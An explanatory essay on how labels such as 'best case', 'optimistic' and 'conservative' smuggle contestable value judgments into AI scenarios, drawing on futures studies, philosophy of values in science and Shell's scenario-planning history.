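# Value Judgments in the Labels of AI Scenarios

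## Scenarios, forecasts and the three questions asked of a future

An AI scenario is a written account of how artificial intelligence might develop over some years and what might follow for work, government, science or human safety. Governments, think tanks and forecasting groups publish these accounts, usually several at a time, for people who have to make decisions about AI before they can see how it turns out. Many of the accounts have names that express a judgment about how good the future would be, such as "best case", "optimistic", "dystopia" or "fizzle". The text mostly describes what happens and sometimes includes a view on how likely it is. These are separate claims, and a reader who doesn't distinguish them can end up believing something the writers never argued for.

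The vocabulary for distinguishing them predates AI scenarios. Most of it comes from futures studies, a loosely defined field that grew out of military planning in the United States and national planning in France after the Second World War.

### Scenario and forecast

A scenario is a description of events that could happen, with or without a probability attached. *The Methodological Basis for Low Carbon Scenarios* (Hughes, 2011) credits Herman Kahn with borrowing the word from the film industry. Kahn wrote about nuclear war at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. In 1967 he and Anthony Wiener described scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events that draw attention to causes and decision points.

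Definitions of "scenario" have multiplied since. Spaniol and Rowland (2019), in *Defining scenario*, searched the planning literature for the phrases "a scenario is" and "scenarios are", kept 77 usable definitions and counted the words. "Future" came up 85 times, "possible" 26 times and "plausible" 19 times. The 26 most common terms did not include "probable", "likely", "good" or "desirable". This partly reflects their sources, which came mainly from one school of scenario planning, with roots at Shell, whose members treat plausibility as the mark of a sound scenario. Other schools start from probable or preferred futures. Still, the count is decent evidence that many practitioners can define their main tool without mentioning probability.

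A forecast is a claim about how likely a defined event or course of events is. The encyclopedia article *Futures Studies as Human and Social Activity* quotes a stricter definition from Erich Jantsch, who in 1967 called a forecast a probabilistic statement about the future made with relatively high confidence. The requirement of high confidence seems unnecessary, since "a 10% chance of flooding" is still a forecast.

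Unlike a bare scenario, a forecast can be checked afterwards. In January 2026 the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) published predictions about what AI would be able to do that year. By early March, its prediction of how long a software task AI could complete half the time already looked too cautious. Later in the year the blog judged that its prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal had failed too, but on a closer look found the case more ambiguous. Scoring a forecast therefore requires a clearly defined event, and it is easy to think an event is clearly defined when it isn't.

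A scenario can be useful even if it carries no probability. According to Hughes, Kahn argued that people should think seriously about nuclear war because doing so would show which civil preparations might let more people survive one, and which political moves would inflame or calm a crisis. A planner can learn both without deciding whether the chance of war is 2% or 20%. The probability matters when someone has to decide how much to spend on this danger and how much on others.

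The missing number is also not a serious problem because detailed stories are almost never likely. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given that the earlier ones did, the whole sequence has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Ten more such steps bring it down to about 1%. The probability of the exact story is therefore a poor guide to the chance of something broadly like it, which is usually what the planner wants to know.

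People who work on AI alignment strategy use scenarios in much the same way. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend, and strategists have to choose research projects, policies and safeguards for it now, before they know whether progress will be fast or slow or how many companies will hold the leading systems. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank CFG, offers five scenarios, ranging from a new slump in AI to an "intelligence explosion" of very rapid progress, so that policymakers can test policies against each and find those that work across them. *The Field of Scenarios*, by Goeminne and Mutombo, calls strategies "robust" if they work under several kinds of outside development. A research programme that needs ten years, for example, is of little help if AI takes over most research in two, but a rule that companies must monitor their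 systems might be useful whether progress is fast or slow.

### Possible, probable, preferable

In 1981 Roy Amara, president of the Institute for the Future, an American research organisation, published an article on the boundaries of futures studies in the magazine *The Futurist*. It sorted the field's work by whether the researcher is exploring possible futures, analysing probable ones or shaping preferable ones. These aims correspond to the questions of what could happen, what is likely to happen and what ought to happen. The division lasted, and when Hughes compared 13 schemes for classifying scenarios, a division like Amara's was among the most common.

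*Forecasting*, an earlier report by Amara and Salancik, suggests a reason for a field concerned with foresight to include the third question. It describes futures research as no less rigorous than scientific prediction but different in purpose. The scientist wants to test a model, while the futures researcher wants a model good enough to let somebody make a choice. Anyone choosing between futures needs some idea of which is better.

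The third question differs in kind from the other two, though. Voros (2017), in *The Futures Cone, use and history*, explains the difference through the verbs people use. A possible future "might" happen, perhaps with the help of knowledge nobody has yet (his example is warp drive). A plausible one "could" happen given how the world seems to work, and a probable one is "likely to" happen, usually because current trends point that way. A preferable future "should" happen, and Voros says explicitly that this judgment is about values, whereas the others are mostly cognitive. A preferred future can therefore fall anywhere on the scale of likelihood, from one that people already expect to one that others consider ridiculous.

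Voros treats all of these classes as subjective judgments that people make in the present and revise later, so the contrast is not between fact and opinion. The Moon landing, for example, was first judged preposterous, then probable, and is now history. The judgments differ in what should change a person's mind. Evidence that chips are getting cheaper should change an estimate of when some AI system will arrive, but it gives nobody a reason to think the arrival good or bad. People typically change their minds about whether they want a future because they have learned something about what it would contain, not how likely it is.

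Likelihood is the probability that a future comes about, given the evidence. Desirability is how good a future is by a stated standard, for stated people, over a stated period. Hughes similarly stipulates that a scenario is preferable only in the context of some defined set of values. Calling a future "desirable" without specifying the standard, the people and the period leaves the claim incomplete. For example, a future full of cheap AI labour might be very good for a company's owners over five years and very bad for its staff over the same period, and over fifty years the answer might change for both.

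### Predictive, exploratory and normative scenarios

*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) turned Amara's division into a classification of scenarios based on what the user needs to know. Predictive scenarios answer the question "What will happen?", exploratory scenarios answer "What can happen?", and normative scenarios answer "How can a specific target be reached?"

Amara's version of the third question invites debate about which future is preferable, whereas the version of Börjeson and colleagues starts from a target that has already been chosen, with or without that debate. A normative scenario can therefore set out in careful detail how to reach a target without giving any reason for wanting to reach it.

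Goeminne and Mutombo describe two forms of predictive scenario. A forecast follows the most likely development, while a what-if scenario traces the consequences of a particular event, which need not be the most likely one. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that studies the course of AI, is a clear example of a forecast. The group defines an "Automated Coder" as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the update, co-author Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this, the date by which he thought it as likely as not to have happened, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's second-quarter update brought its dates slightly closer again. Kahn and Wiener would have refused to call any of this a scenario. Börjeson and colleagues knew that, but included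 predictive work because so many practitioners use the word that way. The shift from 2029 to 2028 is a change in likelihood and doesn't settle whether the earlier date is desirable.

Exploratory scenarios describe several different things that could happen. External scenarios depend on forces the user can't control, while strategic scenarios include the user's own decisions. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK Government Office for Science, is exploratory. It combines six critical uncertainties, the factors its staff thought both most influential and most uncertain, in different ways to produce five contrasting narratives. Policymakers can use all five in planning without predicting which one will happen.

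A normative scenario starts from a desired future and describes how to reach it, either by adjusting present arrangements or, where those block the way, by changing them. One example is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction", but also says it is plausible enough to aim for, which is a claim about possibility. Even an explicit recommendation depends on such a claim, since there is little point in recommending what can't be done.

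Writers on scenarios disagree about what makes a scenario normative. Philippe Durance and Michel Godet, whom Spaniol and Rowland quote, hold that exploratory scenarios are "devoid of human values". In *An updated scenario typology*, van Notten, Rotmans and colleagues (2003) instead see a fair case for calling all scenarios normative, because each reflects the interpretations and interests of the people who made it. The second view is easier to believe. Deciding that a set of AI scenarios should cover jobs but not farm animals, for example, involves a value judgment. But an author can make that decision without making the much stronger judgment that one outcome is best.

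Goeminne and Mutombo expect most actual scenarios to be hybrids, with predictive, exploratory and normative elements in different amounts. This is fine as long as a reader can tell which element is which. Bishop, Hines and Collins, in *The current state of scenario development*, keep the elements in separate steps of a project. The team first describes an expected future and some alternatives, and only then chooses the one it prefers. When a single phrase both describes a future and expresses a preference about it, a reader can have trouble telling the two apart.

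### One sentence taken apart

People often say things like "In the best case, AI automates research by 2028", which sounds like a single claim about timing.

It does describe an event: AI automates research by 2028. The description is loose, because "research" could mean work on AI itself or all of science, and "automates" could mean that AI does most of the work or that no human needs to be involved. The Automated Coder milestone is much tighter, with its test of whom a company would rather lose. But anyone could fix the looseness by adding detail.

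The sentence may also contain a probability claim. The speaker may mean that 2028 is the earliest realistic date, with something like a 10% chance of coming true, or only that it could happen. Because the sentence states no probability, each listener can assume a different one.

A speaker who says "In the best case, AI automates research by 2028" also ranks this future as the best of those they have in mind. The rest of the sentence does little to support that ranking. Somebody who fears that AI will improve faster than anyone can check it might just as naturally say, "In the worst case, AI automates research by 2028." The event, the date and the evidence about whether it will happen are the same, so the ranking must have come from the speaker's own standard, which is missing from both versions. A company that sells AI research tools, a patient waiting for a treatment and a scientist about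 to lose a job each have a standard, and there's no reason to expect the three to agree.

In a planning meeting at an AI company, everybody may understand "best" as "soonest", much as "optimistic" sometimes just means "fast". The sentence probably does no harm there, but readers of a published report lack that context and may not understand "best" the same way.

A fuller version might read: "There is a 10% chance that AI systems will carry out drug research without human scientists by the end of 2028. For patients with diseases that are now untreatable, this would be better than any other future we considered, judged by how many survive over the following ten years." The wording is clumsy, but readers who think 10% is too high can see that they need evidence about AI progress, and those who object to the ranking can ask about people who aren't patients.

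## What the words "best case" and "optimistic" assert

Calling a future the "best case" compares it with other futures. Like any claim about desirability, the comparison needs a standard, a group of people and a period. It also needs a set of futures to choose from. The phrase specifies none of the four. A future is the best case relative to a given set, standard, group and period if no other future in the set scores higher by that standard, for that group, over that period. Changing any of the four can change which future is the best case, even if the events in each future stay the same.

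The set of futures is the easiest of these to overlook. A team that writes five scenarios and calls one the best case may mean only that it beats the other four, and all five could be grim. Or the team may mean the best future anyone could imagine. In everyday planning, people mostly mean something in between. A builder who says "six weeks, best case" means that the job is unlikely to go faster, even if a similar job once took five. The builder is ignoring futures below some level of likelihood, but hardly anyone states that cut-off. If one analyst ignores futures with less than a 10% chance and another ignores those with less than a 1% chance, they could agree on every probability and value judgment and still name different best cases.

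### Four futures, three value profiles

An invented example shows how much depends on the standard. A government department asks for scenarios of AI over the next twenty years and receives four:

- P: AI progress reaches a plateau, and most people have access to the systems.
- C: Progress is rapid, and a few firms control it.
- H: Progress is rapid, and governments and companies hand authority over important decisions to AI systems.
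- S: An international treaty slows progress.

Three groups of officials score each future out of 10. Each group scores by its own value profile, a stated set of priorities.

| Future | Growth first | Human self-government | Avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: plateau, wide access | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| C: rapid, few firms in control | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| H: rapid, authority handed to AI | 9 | 0 | 2 |
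| S: slowed by treaty | 5 | 7 | 9 |

The best case is H for the growth group, P for the self-government group and S for the group worried about catastrophe. H is also the worst case for the other two groups. The scores don't depend on likelihood, and would be the same whether H had a 5% or a 50% chance.

C doesn't come top in any column, but most people care about more than one thing. If growth gets two thirds of the weight and self-government one third, C scores 6.3, ahead of H on 6.0, S on 5.7 and P on 4.7. So each of the four futures is the best case for somebody. With equal weight on all three columns, S wins with 7.0 and H comes last with 3.7. H leads S by 4 points on growth but trails it by 7 in each of the other columns, so H beats S only if growth's weight, w, satisfies 4w > 7(1 − w), which means w must be more than 7/11, or about 64%. The arithmetic assumes that a point is worth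 the same in every column. Somebody who wouldn't give up self-government for any gain elsewhere would reject that assumption.

The other missing terms can also change the ranking or the scores. If nobody had thought of a treaty, P would be the best case for the group worried about catastrophe. The 8 for growth in C measures total output. A trade union that also puts growth first, but means growth in its members' wages, might give C a 3. The 5 for S might be about right over twenty years but too low over a hundred, if the treaty delays growth more than it prevents it.

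### Four meanings of "optimistic"

"Optimistic" is more ambiguous than "best case", because people only sometimes use it to rank futures. Someone who says "I'm optimistic about AI" usually means that a good outcome is likely. That is a claim about probability, but it depends on a value judgment about which outcomes are good. If two officials both think H has an 80% chance, the one who puts growth first is an optimist in this sense, but the one who puts self-government first is not.

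An "optimistic scenario", on the other hand, is usually one in which things go well, however unlikely that is, so even a pessimist can write one. The sentence "even the optimistic scenario has only a 2% chance" makes sense, but it would be a contradiction if "optimistic" always meant that a good outcome was likely.

Modellers often call a single input "optimistic". An optimistic assumption about electricity is that it will be cheap, with everything else in the model unchanged. "Optimistic" here means favourable to whatever the model is meant to produce, such as computing power or company revenue. Cheap electricity might well speed up AI progress and move the world from P towards C, which the self-government group would count as a loss of five points. Anthropic uses "optimistic" in a similar way for scenarios in which alignment turns out to be easy.

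People also use "optimistic" to mean fast, as when they call an early date an "optimistic timeline". In that sense, Kokotajlo became more optimistic when he moved his date for an Automated Coder earlier. But his group also recommends delaying superintelligence, so it doesn't treat sooner as better.

Suppose forecasters give scenario H a 10% chance. H is optimistic if the word means fast. If it means a good outcome, H is optimistic for the growth group and nearly as bad as possible for the other two. And a growth enthusiast who wants H but gives it only a 10% chance isn't optimistic about getting it. A reader who sees the heading "Optimistic scenario" above a description of H can't tell which meaning the author intended, and the author may well never have chosen one.

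### "Conservative" can point in opposite directions

When "optimistic" means fast, "conservative" often means the opposite. A forecaster who wants to avoid overclaiming gives a conservative estimate that AI progress will be slow. Bridge engineers use "conservative" to mean cautious about danger, so their conservative assumption is that lorries will be heavier than expected.

In AI, these two habits lead to dates at opposite ends of the same forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will automate coding by 2028, a 50% chance by 2032 and a 90% chance by 2045. (The dates are invented.) For an investor, the conservative date to plan around is 2045, because paying for a boom that comes late is the worse mistake. An official who has to get safeguards ready would treat 2028 as the conservative date, because it is worse to be unprepared than to be ready early.

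Readers should be suspicious when a report that covers both progress and risk promises "conservative assumptions throughout." Assuming slow progress is a caution against hype in the economic chapter, but carrying that assumption over to the chapter on danger is rather reckless about safety.

### Words that describe and evaluate at once

The obvious remedy is to remove the value judgment from the name and keep the description. The British moral philosopher R. M. Hare thought this was possible in principle for any word that carries a value judgment. Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) describes Hare's view that a word such as "brutality" has a descriptive part, which determines what it applies to, and a prescription, roughly "one ought not to do this". On this view, someone who rejects the prescription could coin a neutral word for exactly the same acts.

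Williams thought this was wrong. He called such concepts "thick" and said they are both world-guided, because the facts determine whether they apply, and action-guiding, because they typically give people reasons to act. People extend a thick word to new cases by relying on the concern that explains why they use it. An outsider who couldn't grasp that concern, even in imagination, wouldn't know which new cases the word applies to, so there may be no neutral word that covers the same cases.

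Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, argues the point with the word "cruel". A historian can use it simply to describe a monarch, perhaps to explain a revolt, while a parent who calls a teacher cruel is criticising him. Hare took the descriptive part of the word's meaning to be something like "causing to suffer deeply". But surgeons before anaesthesia caused dreadful pain and were not normally cruel, and a person who corrupts a gifted youngster to ruin their talent may be extremely cruel even if the youngster never feels any obvious pain. Putnam adds that "suffering" is not a neutral word either.

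The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* lists "best", along with "good" and "bad", as a thin term, which evaluates but describes little or nothing. Deleting "best case" from a scenario's title removes a ranking but no information about events.

"Fizzle" and "dystopia" both contain some description, but they differ on a test from the philosopher John McDowell, which the encyclopedia also covers. The test is whether an outsider who doesn't share the speakers' values could learn to predict where they will apply the word next. She probably could with "fizzle", after seeing a few examples of AI progress petering out. "Dystopia" would be harder, because she would need to know what the speakers dread to decide whether it covers a world with total surveillance and no crime, or one where nobody works and everybody is comfortable. An author can replace "fizzle" with "slow progress"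 and lose only the note of disappointment, but replacing "dystopia" requires an account of what goes wrong, which may well include words like "oppression".

Another option is to keep the value word and redefine it, but this has its own risk. Stevenson (1938), in *Persuasive Definitions*, used that name for definitions that give a familiar word a new descriptive meaning without much changing its emotional force, and that people use, knowingly or not, to redirect what others favour. In his first example, an imaginary community uses "culture" to mean wide reading and acquaintance with the arts, and the word becomes a compliment because people admire those things. When someone then announces that the real meaning of culture is imaginative sensitivity, the word remains a compliment but applies to different people.

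A methods note saying "by 'optimistic' we mean that AI capabilities double every six months" can work the same way. The definition is precise, but "optimistic" still sounds like good news, so the note makes faster progress sound good. Oya, who translated the essay into Spanish, points out that the analysis doesn't depend on Stevenson's general theory of ethics. It requires only that a word can keep its evaluative charge when its factual meaning changes. The note may not persuade anyone, however. Pruś and Aberdein (2022) argue that some definitions aren't persuasive at all, and that persuasive force comes from the context rather than the wording. The same note seems harmless in a spreadsheet that three modellers share, but less so in a two-page summary for a minister.

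Evaluative words can also appear in empirical claims, such as "Publishing AI models openly makes the best case more likely". Alexandrova (2018), in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls a claim "mixed" if it is an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation and the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgment. One of her examples is that long commutes go with lower well-being. To test it, researchers first need to decide whether well-being consists in pleasant feelings, satisfaction with one's life or something like flourishing. Such choices can change the result. She cites a finding that higher income improves how people evaluate their lives but not their emotional well-being. The hypothesis about publishing AI models likewise depends on what "best case" means. If open publication makes P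 more likely and H less likely, the hypothesis is true in the self-government group's sense of the term and false in the growth group's.

Alexandrova sees two main dangers in mixed claims. Researchers may impose a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject, or they may fail to notice that they hold a view. As an example of such inattention, she quotes a UK Treasury economist who declared that "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" Inattention is probably the more common fault with scenario labels, because "best case" is such an ordinary phrase that an author can use it as a column heading without thinking about ethics.

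The philosopher Ernest Nagel offered a way to avoid both dangers. He distinguished appraising something, which means endorsing an ideal and judging whether the thing meets it, from estimating how far it has the features the ideal calls for. Scientists could then stick to estimating and state their claims conditionally, such as "If economic growth is the standard, H is the best of these four futures." Alexandrova objects that somebody still has to choose which standards to use in these conditional claims, and no one can include them all. She also thinks that leaving values to philosophers or politicians would waste what scientists know about them. Developmental psychologists, for example, believe that attachment matters to a child's well-being because they have seen what happens to orphans in institutions.

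Her objection is convincing for well-being research, where value judgments come up at every stage of measurement. It is less convincing against a conditional label on a scenario. A reader can see from three or four value profiles that the ranking depends on the standard, and a forecaster who has learned something about which futures go badly can argue openly for that conclusion. But she is right that choosing the profiles is itself a value judgment. None of the three in the example gives weight to the interests of the AI systems, and some people would object to that.

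### The smuggling argument

The complaint against evaluative labels can be put as an argument:

1. An author who gives a future an evaluative label ranks it as better or worse than other futures.
2. The ranking is contestable, in that reasonable people who know the same facts would rank the futures differently.
3. The author presents the exercise as a description of what may happen.
4. Readers take in the ranking without examining it.

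The labels "best case" and "optimistic" leave readers with a contestable value judgment that nobody has defended to them. Calling this "smuggling" suggests that the author intends it, but an author can also do it through inattention.

Authors who use these labels are not always ranking futures. Computer scientists call the input that a sorting program finishes in the fewest steps its best case, and nobody takes this as a value judgment. Hare describes a boy who hits a classmate for spitting in his face, hears from the teacher that this was rude, and later agrees with a grin. "Rude" seems to have lost its force here, but Putnam replies that it still counts against the act and the boy simply thinks the classmate deserved it. That is why "it is sometimes right to be rude" is worth saying, while "it is sometimes right to go to a restaurant" is not. Similarly, "the optimistic scenario is terrifying"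 is a striking claim about AI only because "optimistic" normally suggests something good.

This also answers much of the defence that labels are harmless shorthand. Colleagues may understand the shorthand, but other readers could interpret "optimistic" in at least four ways. The label also saves very little space, since "fast progress, few firms" is hardly longer than "optimistic scenario".

The four futures show that a ranking can be contestable, but some rankings are hardly contestable, if at all. Nearly everyone agrees that human extinction would be bad. If it were added to the table as a fifth future, it would score 0 in every column. It would tie with H on self-government, which suggests that the profile should also count survival. Alexandrova's rule for such cases is to check whether a claim holds on all the value views in dispute. If it does, there is no need to settle the dispute.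 "Extinction would be a catastrophe" easily passes this test, so there is no good reason to ask scenario writers for a neutral substitute.

"Worst case" is a little less safe even here, because some philosophers think a future of vast and lasting suffering would be worse than extinction. More importantly, people who agree about extinction can still disagree about the order of P, C, H and S, or about how much growth to give up to make extinction one percentage point less likely, so agreeing on what to avoid doesn't settle which remaining scenario is the "best case".

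Writers of predictive or exploratory scenarios generally present them as descriptive. *AI 2040* says that it is a recommendation, so nobody can fairly accuse it of hiding a preference, though it still needs to justify that preference to readers. The hard cases are hybrids whose introductions explain that one scenario is a hope and the others are possibilities. Someone who copies the summary chart into a presentation will copy the labels without that explanation.

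The weakest premise is that readers accept the ranking without examining it. This is an empirical claim, and experiments on whether people think an outcome likelier because they want it address a slightly different question. Alexandrova says her own field has no data on whether people treat mixed claims more dogmatically than other claims. The answer probably depends on the reader. A campaigner for an AI treaty who finds S under the heading "pessimistic" will object at once, while someone new to the subject may well assume that the experts have good reasons for the label.

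Without that premise, the conclusion about readers fails, but a smaller complaint still holds. An author who calls a future the best case asserts a ranking, and if the exercise contains only events and probabilities, the author gives no support for it. Like a statistic without a source, an unsupported ranking is a fault even if no reader believes it.

### Values in every forecast

Somebody could accept all this and still find it pointless because no forecast is free of values anyway. The classic source is Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Rudner argued that scientists accept and reject hypotheses, and since evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. That depends on how serious a mistake would be, in the ordinary ethical sense. For example, we should want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain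 a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had asked themselves the question in that form.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let others decide what to do. Forecasters will find this attractive, since it describes their job. But Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 30% accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 30%, and so must still decide how much evidence is enough.

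Rudner's answer seems right but less damaging than he thought. A forecaster has to decide whether to publish an estimate of 30% or spend another month checking it, and the stakes properly affect that decision. But they are no reason to publish 40% instead. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but repairs it for scientists who advise governments. She concludes that these advisers have to make value judgments for deep-seated practical reasons. Scenario writers are mostly in the same position, because they have to reduce a lot of uncertain evidence to a few pages for people who will act on it.

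Heather Douglas, another philosopher of science, gives the best modern version of Rudner's case. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, she describes a 1978 study in which toxicologists gave rats one of three doses of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, or none. After two years they killed the rats and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups looked at the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many of the rats had liver cancer. Calling too few of the doubtful slides cancerous makes dioxin look safer than it is, while calling too many invites needless regulation. Experts have to decide which error to guard against more carefully before they have any data to report, and that decision is partly ethical. Douglas says that people also need value judgments to decide whether a descriptive label is accurate enough. That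 applies to neutral scenario names too, since somebody has to decide how fast progress must be to count as "rapid progress".

Douglas's answer to the worry about bias helps explain why someone might object to "best case" even if the neutral names also involve values. In *Values in Science*, she distinguishes the roles that a value can play. It has an indirect role when it helps to settle how much evidence is enough, given what would follow from a mistake. It has a direct role when it is itself a reason for a choice. Douglas accepts the direct role when scientists choose a topic or refuse to use a painful method on monkeys. She objects to it when they judge evidence, because wanting a drug to be safe would then count in favour of its being safe.

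By this standard, an author may write about S because treaties matter to her, and may demand stronger evidence before telling a government that H is unlikely, but she must not think H unlikely because she hates it. The label "best case" doesn't help her choose a topic or decide how much evidence to require. Rudner and Douglas show that a forecaster has to decide how sure she must be before making a claim, but this doesn't mean she has to say whether the outcome would be good.

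Elliott, in *Direct and Indirect Roles for Values in Science*, thinks the distinction needs clarifying, because it could be about the logic of an inference or about which consequences of accepting a claim matter. Others, including Daniel Steel and Kyle Powys Whyte, doubt that anyone could enforce it, because scientists often don't know what influenced them. Douglas replies that one can look at how people respond to evidence over time. If new results reduce the uncertainty and a scientist's claim doesn't change, then either he is extraordinarily worried about one kind of error or he is using his values as evidence, and either is a reason not to rely on him. Forecasters who publish regular updates with reasons, as the AI Futures Project does, are easier to check in this way than most scientists.

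Some critics also find Douglas too strict about values. *The Risk of Using Inductive Risk to Challenge the Value-Free Ideal* argues that Rudner's argument keeps a central assumption of its opponents, that social values never have a proper role in determining what the evidence is. Matthew Brown adds that value judgments can come out of careful inquiry, so evidence shouldn't automatically take priority over them. Douglas worries, with good reason, that such views make it hard to say what should happen when strong evidence supports something we would hate to be true. Scenario writers face that situation whenever the future they fear looks probable.

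Elliott would instead judge scientists by their goals and by how openly they communicate their values. On his view, a scientist who needs a quick answer may accept a less accurate test, as long as she makes clear that speed is her goal. He allows values a larger role than Douglas would, but an author who writes "best case" without saying what it is best for would fail his standard too.

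## Good and bad futures in Shell's scenario method and in futures studies

Planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell came to distrust labels such as "best case" because they found that managers who were given a good future and a bad one didn't learn much from either. This objection is more practical than the main one discussed so far, that an author who uses "best case" ranks a future without defending the ranking. Shell's experience matters outside the oil business because many others copied its method. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) cites a US government report estimating that 85% of the scenario studies it surveyed were based on Shell's process or derived from it.

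### How Pierre Wack's team built scenarios

Pierre Wack, a French economist, directed Shell's work on the business environment from 1971 to 1981 and later described it in two articles for the *Harvard Business Review*. In the first, *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) argued that forecasts are dangerous because they are so often right. Forecasters usually assume that tomorrow will be much like today, so they miss the big changes, when a company most needs warning. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median of five prominent forecasts was that the US economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

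Wack wanted managers to reason about uncertainty, and he began by separating it from what was already settled. Once heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, for example, people can expect its effects at Rishikesh within two days and at Allahabad three or four days later.

At Shell, Wack saw a mismatch between how much oil importing countries would want and how much exporting countries had reason to sell. Japan's demand was growing by about 20% a year, and American output had peaked. Oil companies expected Saudi Arabia to pump 20 million barrels a day by 1985. But its government couldn't usefully spend that much income, and money in the bank would lose value to inflation, so it made sense to leave the oil in the ground. Iran could spend the money, but its reserves would soon run down, so it had reason to prefer higher prices to higher output. No exporter had both ample reserves and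 ample use for the cash. By 1973 Wack considered a steep price rise predetermined by this mismatch, though he didn't know when it would come, how large it would be or how governments would react.

The team then built a few internally consistent futures. In September 1972 it showed Shell's top management six of them, in two families. The A scenarios all included an oil supply crisis around 1975 and differed in the response: private enterprise dealt with it, governments intervened, or nobody found a solution. The B scenarios assumed, as most Shell managers did, that enough energy would somehow be found, and set out what else would have to be true for that to happen.

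One B scenario, nicknamed "three miracles" by the team, required large oil finds in every promising region at once. It also required exporters who were happy to drain their reserves for their customers, and a world without wars or accidents, since there would be no spare capacity to cover them. Shell's exploration staff gave the finds a 30% chance in each region. If there were only three regions and their results were independent, the chance of finding enough oil in all of them would be 0.3³, or just under 3%, and the scenario would still need the other two miracles.

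The last step was to use the scenarios to change what managers took for granted, and at first it mostly failed. The audiences enjoyed the presentations, but no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on them. Wack concluded that managers decide from a mental model of their world, and that a scenario has little effect unless it changes that model. So in 1973, before the Arab oil embargo began in October, the team made the crisis its standard expectation and dropped the B family. It added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the crisis came five or fifteen years late, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early. The planners told exploration managers that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and refiners that their industry was about to become a low-growth one.

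In a history of its scenarios, Shell (2013) credits the early ones with billions of dollars in financial gains. But Wilkinson, a former Shell planner, and Kupers, a former Shell executive, interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the work and found no solid examples of Shell anticipating events better than other companies, despite the legend that it foresaw the 1973 oil crisis. Their account is more convincing, since they admire the method and had good reason to repeat the legend. They think the method helped indirectly, by making leaders more comfortable with uncertainty and quicker to adapt.

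Wilkinson and Kupers also write that Wack and his colleague Ted Newland avoided both probabilistic forecasts and normative statements. They didn't attach numerical probabilities to whole stories, but Wack constantly judged likelihood. He called the A family the most likely outcome and each of the three miracles extremely unlikely. Some later planners are stricter. In *Seven Sure-fire Ways to Do Scenario Planning Badly*, Ramirez, Lang and Peterson (2021) hold that probabilities are impossible to use in the radically uncertain conditions that useful scenarios explore. Shell, however, described one of its own scenarios, Depression 2.0, as "unlikely" in *Signals & Signposts*, a commentary from after the 2008 financial crisis.

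### Heaven, hell and the middle way

The three-miracles scenario was close to a best case for an oil company that wanted to expand, and for its customers. Wack objected that the second miracle projected the consumers' values onto the producers, which he called "a kind of Western cultural imperialism". The scenario was implausible partly because it was good only for the company and its customers, and the producers could refuse to do what it required of them. A team that describes the future it wants can easily forget to ask why everyone else would go along with it.

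Wilkinson and Kupers explain Shell's general reluctance to prefer one scenario by comparing good and bad futures to heaven and hell, because people learn nothing from the first and don't want to go near the second. A manager has few decisions to make if everything turns out well, and may stop reading if everything turns out badly. The claim about bad futures seems a bit too simple. Wack deliberately showed exploration managers a future in which they lost most of their concessions, which was a very bad outcome for them. That scenario was useful because he gave reasons for it and left them something to do about it.

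Shell's early sets had six or seven scenarios. By the mid-1970s it commonly used three, and managers were tempted to choose the middle one as a best guess. Two became the norm in 1989. But *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001), a summary of Wack's two articles, reports his warning that an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario will tempt managers to "split the difference". Wack's own ideal was three scenarios, with two describing different worlds and a surprise-free one to show how fragile current assumptions were.

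In one of Wack's examples of a bad set of scenarios, a planner offers two for 1995, oil at $20 a barrel and oil at $40, and the manager budgets for $30. Suppose the price depends on whether a group of exporters holds together, so that oil costs $40 if it does and $20 if it breaks up. Then oil would not cost $30 in either case. A manager who had read about the exporters as well as the prices might have watched for signs of a split. Ramirez and colleagues similarly refuse to call "high", "medium" and "low" versions of a forecast scenarios, because they are only runs of the same model with one parameter changed.

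The number of scenarios therefore matters less than whether they lie on a single scale, and their names can put them on one. Two futures might differ in who governs, how people work and which countries trade with each other, but calling them "optimistic" and "pessimistic" invites readers to treat them as two ends of a scale and look for the middle.

These warnings come from experience in meetings, and none of these writers reports a controlled comparison. Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019) recount in *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems* that business academics have long complained that scenario planning is more an art than a science. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and avoiding it takes very little effort.

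### Best and worst corners in a two-by-two grid

Wilkinson and Kupers say that four-box grids were never core to Shell's scenario practice. They trace many people's association of Shell with the grid to Peter Schwartz, who ran its scenario team in the early 1980s and later promoted grids at a consulting firm. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *The Scenario Planning Paradox*, credit Schwartz's 1991 book *The Art of the Long View* with popularizing the grid. The planner picks two uncertainties, draws each as an axis with two ends, and writes a story for each box. The method is quick to teach and works for almost any subject.

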